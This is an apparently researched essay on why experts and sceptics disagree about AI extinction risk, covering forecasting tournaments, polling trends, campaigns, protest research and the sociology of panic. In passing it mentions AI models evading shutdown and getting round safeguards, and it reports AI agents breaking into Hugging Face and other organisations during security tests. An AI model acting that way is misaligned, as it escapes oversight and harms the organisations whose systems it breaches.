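*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a critic who accused worried experts of spending "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity" and playing out doom scenarios that would have little to do with reality. Peter McCluskey gave the accusation some support when he wrote on LessWrong that he had spent so much time there that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress in AI was hype. He said this left him unprepared to argue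 with them.

Members reply with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that a science makes real progress only after its practitioners stop explaining everything to outsiders and start to assume shared knowledge. Yudkowsky saw some truth in that. One of his readers answered that excluding dissenters helps a group get further if it is right, but also speeds a mistaken group towards the wrong things.

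Members also suspect that the sceptics are the ones who haven't heard enough. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing in *The Extinction Tournament* about a contest between experts and skilled forecasters, thought many contestants had never encountered the arguments about extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short for even a clever person to absorb them. Critics and members therefore disagree about which side would change its mind, but both complaints imply that a long argument between them should bring their views closer.

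### The persuasion tournament

The contest Alexander discussed was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, and they could win prize money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

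Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12 per cent chance of at least a lesser catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 and 2.13 per cent.

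The tournament loosely resembled a debate between the forums and their critics, because about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the difference may come from a general outlook that people had before they read anything about AI.

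Participants gave less flattering reasons for the stalemate. About half of the experts dropped out, as did 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a forecast and waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Others blamed the comment threads or said team loyalties made people stubborn.

### Eight weeks with the other side

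The Forecasting Research Institute removed many of these obstacles in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

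The organisers paid participants by the hour. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's views. Everyone estimated, at the start and the end, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
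|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' result is evidence against the idea that anyone who spends long enough with the case for AI risk will become alarmed. Before the discussions, the organisers asked them to read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Most also questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and ended up about as unconvinced as before. By contrast, the audience at Harvard raised its average estimate by 6 points in an hour. However, the organisers chose sceptics who had already taken part in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, so these sceptics were unusually hard to persuade.

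Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is weak evidence that leaving their silo calmed them, because only one of the six cited a better understanding of the evidence, in this case how often other species had died out after humans arose. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. These three thought growing public concern made catastrophe less likely because it made a political response more likely. A fall in experts' estimates can therefore result from successful campaigning.

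The project tested the concerned side less thoroughly. The median member of that side spent only 31 hours on the work, and the organisers did not assign it a comparable list of sceptical essays.

### Why they still disagreed

The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. If the gap had existed because each camp knew only its own arguments, as the theory of pooled arguments would suggest, it should have shrunk a good deal. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

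The two sides gave the same arguments different weights. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and discussing AI gives people little help in choosing between them.

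The size of the gap was also an obstacle. To go from 0.1 to 20 per cent, a sceptic has to move from odds of 1:999 to 1:4, an increase of about 250 times. That would take roughly eight independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds. A consistent sceptic also couldn't expect to become much more worried soon. If she gives a 0.1 per cent chance today, she can't also think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will reach 1 per cent by 2030, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

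Participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive result would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while a negative one would reassure the other side. On average, though, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Participants made these forecasts in 2023, before AI models had begun to find ways around safeguards, so they might answer differently today.

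Learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would also have changed both groups' views. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would assume that trusted peers had learned something new, though social pressure could have the same effect. This finding is the most relevant to forums because, if members wait for people they respect to change their minds first, a forum can hold the same view for years and then change quickly.

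Long arguments in other fields also tend to end without anyone clearly changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs, and about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of the two camps into definitions, facts, causes and morals. This can help locate a disagreement, but it doesn't measure how the podcast affects listeners.

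The camps were closer on some questions than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned participants a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Several sceptics also called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

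### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. Both camps had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
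|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

People with more ties to the forums were thus less surprised by what AI could do, which is evidence against the claim that their silo had detached them from reality. But the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since they all resulted from rapid improvement in language models. Someone can also predict progress correctly and still be wrong about whether it will lead to extinction.

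Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. People's accuracy barely correlated with how much long-term risk they saw, so the Forecasting Research Institute could not use it to decide whose view of extinction risk deserved more trust.

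The next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The experts thought this 9 per cent likely, and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

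## Have campaigns made the public more worried about AI?

Forum members and tournament experts are a tiny part of the public that campaigners want to reach. Americans are more worried about AI than they were just after ChatGPT came out, and their worry rose fastest around the time campaigners published their first two big open letters. But many people also tried a chatbot for the first time in those months. Concern about extinction then fell for more than a year while the campaigns continued.

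### Letters, a book and the replies to them

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. PauseAI and ControlAI began campaigning that year.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026 employees of AI companies also issued a warning, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

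Opponents of these campaigns have also been active, so polls measure how people respond to both alarm and reassurance. Andreessen's essay on moral panic came out a week after the extinction statement. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict regulation of AI. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) describes technology leaders trying to calm fears about jobs, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

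### What repeated questions show

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare. Comparing polls with different wording can be misleading. In April 2023, 69 per cent of Americans in a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In September 2026, 48 per cent wanted a pause, according to a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). These polls don't show that support fell by 21 points, because the 2023 question told people that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for the pause.

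A few pollsters have each asked the same question about AI several times. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and has since repeated the question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) tracks how many workers fear that AI will make their own jobs obsolete.

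| What Americans said | Results over time |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
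| AI will reduce the number of American jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |

On Pew's question, general concern nationwide rose by 14 points in less than eight months and stopped rising after August 2023. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small differences since then could easily be chance. An article by Pew Research Center (2026) says Americans have become "increasingly worried" over the years, which is true if the comparison starts in 2021, before that rise.

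The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell after 2023 but had returned almost to its starting level by 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 per cent to 47 per cent over the same period. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen by about 5 points. Americans also say they know more about AI than they did in 2024, so familiarity has not reassured the young.

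Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, although both campaign groups were active throughout. YouGov (2023) recorded part of the fall in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives the low point of 36 per cent. The later rise from 37 to 43 per cent is less certain. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March survey was about as precise, a difference between the two would need to be nearly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

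The first reading may also have been unusually high. YouGov took it within two weeks of the pause letter, and asked about extinction after a question that described the letter. Later that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives who did went from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. National concern is therefore probably higher than in 2023, unless moderates became much less worried.

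Results from polls in autumn 2026 differed widely depending on whether respondents were asked how concerned they were about extinction or how likely they thought it was. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In the Politico poll, 37 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore cite very different figures to describe much the same public.

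In the poll Jain reports, only about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two political issues. Since 6 per cent put AI in their top two, roughly two-thirds of that group must have had some reason other than expecting extinction. The poll was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI is becoming a more important issue.

Support for rules is much wider. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China.

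None of these questions about rules has been asked for long enough to show whether campaigns raised support for regulation. Polls on the speed of AI come slightly closer. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll said AI was moving too quickly. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 63 per cent said much the same in a YouGov poll in July, and 64 per cent in an AP-NORC poll in October. Because the three pollsters used slightly different words, their results can't establish a small increase, but a large one between July and October looks unlikely.

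### Britain before the summer

In April 2026 researchers at King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the United Kingdom. Their *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 41 per cent were afraid of AI and 48 per cent would rather avoid technologies based on it. Respondents worried most about jobs, and 69 per cent were concerned about the economic impact of job losses. Twenty-two per cent thought AI would eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest. Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*, also describes strong support for tighter regulation.

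University students were more favourable towards AI than the general public, but also more fearful of it. Among students, 43 per cent thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24 per cent of the public, and 34 per cent expected unrest, compared with 22 per cent.

The survey suggests that people find reassuring forecasts hard to believe. Fifty-six per cent thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Dario Amodei predicted in 2025. Only 25 per cent thought AI was likely to create nearly twice as many jobs worldwide as it destroyed, although the World Economic Forum had forecast this. The survey did not test whether hearing either forecast changed anyone's mind.

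This was the first wave of a new tracker, so it can't show a trend, and it focused on work rather than extinction. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. But when YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9 to 16 per cent in each country included AI, compared with 53 to 65 per cent for nuclear war. Most Britons seem willing to worry about AI if a pollster raises the subject, though few would pick it as the greatest threat.

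After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry. The next wave of the King's survey could show whether the increase lasts.

### Separating campaigns from everything else

If campaigns drive public worry, it should rise after they publish something prominent and not before. The timing gives them only partial support.

| Period | Campaigns and warnings | Other events | Change in a repeated poll |
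|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Pause letter, extinction statement | Spread of ChatGPT, release of GPT-4 | Pew: general concern up 14 points |
| April 2023 to December 2024 | PauseAI and ControlAI active | Wider use of chatbots | YouGov: extinction concern down 10 points |
| March to June 2025 | *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of catastrophe | Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs | YouGov: extinction concern up 6 points |
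| 2025 to 2026 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book, superintelligence statement | Job fears, disputes over data centres | Gallup: "more harm than good" up 8 points |
| March to September 2026 | Employees' letter, company heads' call for a slower pace | AI agents enter real systems | Quinnipiac: expected harm in daily life little changed |

Of the changes in public worry, the 2023 jump best fits the campaigns, but the arrival of chatbots could explain it just as well. Pew ran a survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had not tried it. By its next survey, both letters had appeared and the technology had become familiar. The letters also needed the technology to get attention, because a warning about systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have meant little to people who had never heard of GPT-4. It may therefore be impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the product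 and how much from the campaign.

Later polling suggests that the extinction campaigns didn't sustain general concern, because Pew's figure stayed at about 50 per cent while YouGov's measure of extinction concern fell. The letters may have temporarily raised fear of extinction, much as *The Day After* briefly made nuclear war more vivid, while more ordinary worries kept general concern high. That would fit Weiss-Blatt's remark that extinction stories failed to resonate. But without a measurement of extinction concern from before the pause letter, nobody can say how large any rise was.

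The increase recorded in June 2025 came too early for the book or the superintelligence statement to have caused it. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April, might have contributed, as might Amodei's warning about jobs in May. Fear for jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the same YouGov survey only 31 per cent of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48 per cent in August 2024.

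Job fears look more important in 2026. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found them rising, and Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent. CBS News reports that people who think AI will soon take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. These fears rose despite the reassurances from company leaders, though they might have risen further without the reassurances.

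Disputes over data centres gave people another reason to dislike AI, one that has little to do with extinction. In one early 2026 poll, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, and 21 per cent named job losses. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. By October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres. People who fear higher electricity bills may well tell pollsters that AI does more harm than good.

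During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In March, before these incidents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. By the end of September, 53 per cent expected more harm than good, which Quinnipiac called little changed. The incidents, the employees' letter and the warnings from company heads therefore can't have caused the earlier increase.

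This is only weak evidence that those events had no effect, because someone can be shocked by the attack on Hugging Face without expecting AI to make her own daily life worse. YouGov reported in the headline for its 18–21 September poll that concerns were "rising quickly". Both results could be right if people came to see AI as more dangerous but didn't expect it to cause more trouble in their own lives.

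A campaign can persuade its audience without measurably changing a national poll. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million views. If every view came from a different American adult, out of about 270 million, and the episode made an extra 10 per cent of viewers worried, the national share would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A message with the same effect would have to reach 60 per cent of adults to produce the 6-point rise that YouGov recorded in 2025. Campaigners have little hope of reaching that many people unless journalists and politicians repeat what they say.

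Researchers could learn more by taking a survey that was already under way when a letter or book came out and comparing people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. No published study seems to have done this for any of the events in the chronology. The closest is a Yahoo/YouGov survey that ran from 23 to 27 October 2025, starting the day after the superintelligence statement, but it has no matching survey from the week before. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 per cent in that survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so many respondents evidently did not share the campaigners' view of the danger.

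An organisation could instead advertise in a random half of the country's media markets and poll both halves. It would need about 9,400 respondents in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference in a belief that about 40 per cent of people hold. It would need more if people in the same market resemble each other. Pew's 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents altogether. The experiment would show the effect of the advertising, but if politicians or national newspapers noticed the campaign, people in both halves would hear about it.

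### When company heads and the president disagree

Most people can't check for themselves whether an AI agent is dangerous, so they may rely on signals from leaders they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. If leaders of both parties send the same signal, their supporters have little reason to split over the issue. A split becomes more likely if people notice that the leaders disagree.

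In September 2026 Elon Musk joined Altman in backing Amodei's call to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Trump rejected guardrails and, according to The Blaze, opposed the ban because he thought America should lead the AI race. If voters take cues from the politicians they support, Trump's supporters should have become less worried about AI than other Americans, or at least more hostile to AI rules.

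Before that dispute, the parties looked similar on some measures. According to Pew figures reprinted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but the two were level on Pew's general question by June 2025. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. A July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found almost no difference between the parties in how many people saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society.

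Other measures do show a gap, including YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 (Pew) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society, July 2026 (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 85% | 84% | 1 |
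| AI is advancing too quickly, July 2026 (YouGov) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Safety matters more than innovation, September 2026 (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The risks of AI are very serious, September 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |

About the same share of Democrats and Republicans see some risk from AI, but Democrats are much more likely to call it very serious. The size of the party gap therefore depends on the level of worry being measured. However, CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow party.

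Cues from September can't explain all of the partisan gap, because Democrats were already 12 points more likely in July to say AI was advancing too quickly. Liberals' and conservatives' views on extinction diverged between 2023 and September 2026, but YouGov's comparison doesn't show when. ControlAI's hope that extinction need not divide left from right looks less plausible than it did in 2023, though the division may be due more to who is associated with AI than to anything the campaign said.

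Trump's supporters have not simply adopted his view either. In the mid-September poll of likely voters, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure. In the Politico poll, right-leaning respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 44 to 40 per cent. Both polls came within days of the dispute, so many people may not have heard his view.

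It is also unclear whether the company heads were persuasive. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in them. A warning from a distrusted businessman may still persuade people if it seems to go against his interests, but anyone who accepts Weiss-Blatt's idea of "AI Panic Marketing" would see it as advertising. Testing for either reaction would require asking the same question before and after the warnings and reporting the results by party.

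Party differences can also reflect who holds office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat may want AI regulated but not trust the Trump administration to write the rules. In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see the benefits of a range of AI applications more favourably.

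### Does disruptive protest help or hurt?

Protesters can attract attention by blocking a road or damaging property, but the people watching may turn against them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) call this *The Activist's Dilemma*. They ran six experiments on reactions to protests by different movements, including animal-rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigners. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less, largely regardless of their previous opinions. Participants tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

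A disruptive group may still help its more moderate allies. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two online experiments on the animal-rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they also learned about a radical one in the same movement. The moderate group behaved the same way in either case, but it seemed more reasonable compared with people who destroyed property. The effect came from the radical group's tactics rather than its demands.

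The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different groups. If they apply to AI, activists who chained a laboratory's doors shut would lose support but make PauseAI's legal marches look more acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for a worldwide shutdown would not by itself make a six-month pause look moderate.

Neither paper tested protest about AI, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The result could differ for AI because few people know the groups well enough to tell them apart. Someone who sees a blockade on the news may blame everyone who warns about AI, including a moderate group like PauseAI, which would then gain nothing from the contrast.

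Support for a group is also a poor measure of concern about the danger it describes. A driver stuck behind a blockade could despise the protesters but become more worried about superintelligence after hearing on the radio why they were there. To test how protests affect each attitude, researchers could show people news reports of a legal march, a blockade, a march and a blockade by different groups, or no protest, and then ask separate questions about the protesters, the risk from AI and rules on AI.

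## Can public alarm about AI turn into panic?

Panic, unlike alarm, is a way of acting, such as running away, and sociologists have spent decades looking for it in fires, floods and plane crashes. Someone who blockades a laboratory because of AI is alarmed but isn't panicking in this sense. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Andreessen mean something else when they call the reaction to AI a technopanic or a moral panic, and that claim needs different evidence.

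### What frightened people do

By 1993 the Disaster Research Center, an American institute that the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli co-founded, had done more than 535 field studies of disasters. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, Quarantelli (1993) concludes that victims are usually frightened but hardly ever flee wildly or break down. They search for relatives and friends, and other people head towards the scene to help.

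Some events that look like panics are not. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in its Cabaret Room, and when staff told them to leave, most queued calmly at two side exits. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables. But Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that they did not shove weaker people aside, and that panic probably caused none of the deaths. He thinks more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

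Two years later, eleven people died in a crush at a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 8,000 were waiting outside a building whose designers had not planned for such a crowd, and around 25 fell after the doors opened. People nearby formed a cordon to protect them, but those further back kept pushing, unaware that anyone had fallen.

Survivors often say "panic" when they mean fear. After American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed and burned in Little Rock in 1999, one man said "panic set in". He then described helping to pull open a hole in the fuselage and letting a flight attendant and at least six other people out before him.

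Panic flight occasionally happens. According to Quarantelli, it requires that people see a sudden, direct threat to their lives in a confined space, believe they can still escape by their own efforts, and expect no help from those around them. A nightclub fire can meet these conditions, but a flood across a whole town usually doesn't. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, notes that people who see no way out, for example in a sunken submarine, do not panic. Mawson (2005) adds that people who do flee tend to head for what is familiar, whether or not it is safe.

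Judged by these conditions, fear of extinction from AI is unlikely to make people flee, because the danger has no location and they would have nowhere to go. Despair seems more likely.

The evidence that panic is rare has limits. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed enough disasters to prove it statistically, and *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke 2003) says only that panic is rare "at least in the United States". The finding also depends partly on how panic is defined. Clarke does not count running from the falling World Trade Center as panic, because running was sensible, but someone who used the word for any terrified flight would find more of it. These researchers also mostly studied people during or soon after a physical emergency, whereas people may dread AI for years without anything happening to them.

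### Officials who expect panic

Officials who wrongly expect the public to panic can cause harm. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) considers three possibilities: that people in power fear panic, that they cause it, and that they panic themselves. Other writers often use the term "elite panic" more narrowly. *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, from The Scholar's Stage, uses it to mean a fearful distrust of the public that leads officials to restrict information.

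Clarke recounts that during the Three Mile Island accident, the company's representatives failed to tell even government officials how serious the situation was, because they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". A note added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, says that some officials and experts knew the 2004 Asian tsunami might be coming but gave no warning for fear of causing panic. According to Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), Chinese officials told the World Health Organization in January 2020 that they needed help informing the public about the new coronavirus "without causing panic". They had been saying publicly that sustained transmission between people was unlikely, while the country's top health official was privately warning hospitals to prepare for a severe challenge.

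Officials who say they are withholding information to prevent panic may be using that as an excuse to hide a mistake. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". But false reassurance is clearly harmful. The US Army said none of the chemical weapons it was destroying could leak, and then mustard gas and sarin did. Clarke fears that people who have learned to distrust the Army may ignore it in a real emergency. An AI company that concealed a dangerous incident to keep people calm would run the same risk, and would also deprive them of evidence they need to judge whether their alarm is justified.

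### The Martian invasion of 1938

On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The broadcast became the standard example of mass panic, largely because of a 1940 book by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who blamed the panic on listeners' lack of "critical ability".

Cantril estimated that six million people heard the programme, that 1.7 million of them took it for news and that 1.2 million were frightened. Quarantelli's figure is lower, with only 12 per cent of the audience believing the story at all. On either figure, most listeners were not fooled. Quarantelli's more serious objection is that Cantril relied on newspapers rather than his survey for his stories of people fleeing, and most of those reports were sensationalised anecdotes. The media historians Jefferson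 Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising.

Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues later studied a similar case in Sweden much more carefully. In 1973 a radio station broadcast a fictional news report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. The researchers surveyed the public and found that fewer than 10 per cent of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything in response and nobody had fled. Media reports of panic over AI would need checking against similar surveys.

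### Is it a moral panic?

A moral panic can occur without anybody fleeing. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his book about the reaction to mods and rockers, two youth groups whose members scuffled at English seaside resorts in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the fighting and predicted more, the police and courts cracked down, and the young people became "folk devils" whom others could blame for wider social troubles.

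The term "moral panic" has since become a common insult. Cavanagh (2008) describes an argument that people now use it mainly to accuse journalists of scandal-mongering. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed a more careful test, with five criteria for a moral panic. Evidence from American polls fits some of these criteria better than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | How well AI fits |
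|---|---|---|
| Concern | Measurably greater worry about a group or its conduct | Well: about half of Americans are more concerned than excited |
| Hostility | Anger at the people held responsible | Partly: 74% have little or no trust in the heads of AI companies |
| Consensus | Wide agreement that the threat is real and serious | Partly: 86% want independent safety standards, but about a third see a high risk of extinction |
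| Disproportion | Worry greater than the danger justifies | In dispute |
| Volatility | Worry that erupts suddenly and may soon fade | Partly: general concern has been steady since 2023, but attention jumped in autumn 2026 |

Cohen described hostility toward mods and rockers, who were teenagers with little power to answer back. Hostility toward the heads of AI companies is different because they can hire lobbyists and address the United Nations. People can also distrust these executives without being angry at them.

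Volatility in public concern is also ambiguous, since a sudden rise could be a sign of a moral panic or a reasonable response to sudden news. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. The rise came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

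Without disproportion, the other four criteria could describe a sensible reaction to a real danger. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest looking for exaggerated or invented figures, and for a danger that gets much more attention than another that is at least as harmful. These tests work for a danger with a record, but extinction from AI has no casualty figures to exaggerate, and comparing it with another danger requires estimating its probability, which people disagree about. Someone who puts the chance near zero may think one protest march is an overreaction, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent may find it bizarre that 21 issues mattered more to voters.

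Researchers can still check narrower claims for exaggeration, such as claims about how many jobs AI has already eliminated. If campaigners inflated those figures, that would be evidence that alarm about jobs is disproportionate, but not that alarm about extinction is.

### Earlier technologies and false alarms

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The psychologist Amy Orben uses this example in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), where she argues that such worries recur in four stages. A new technology spreads, especially among the young, and adults worry about its effects. Politicians then turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can give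 good advice, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

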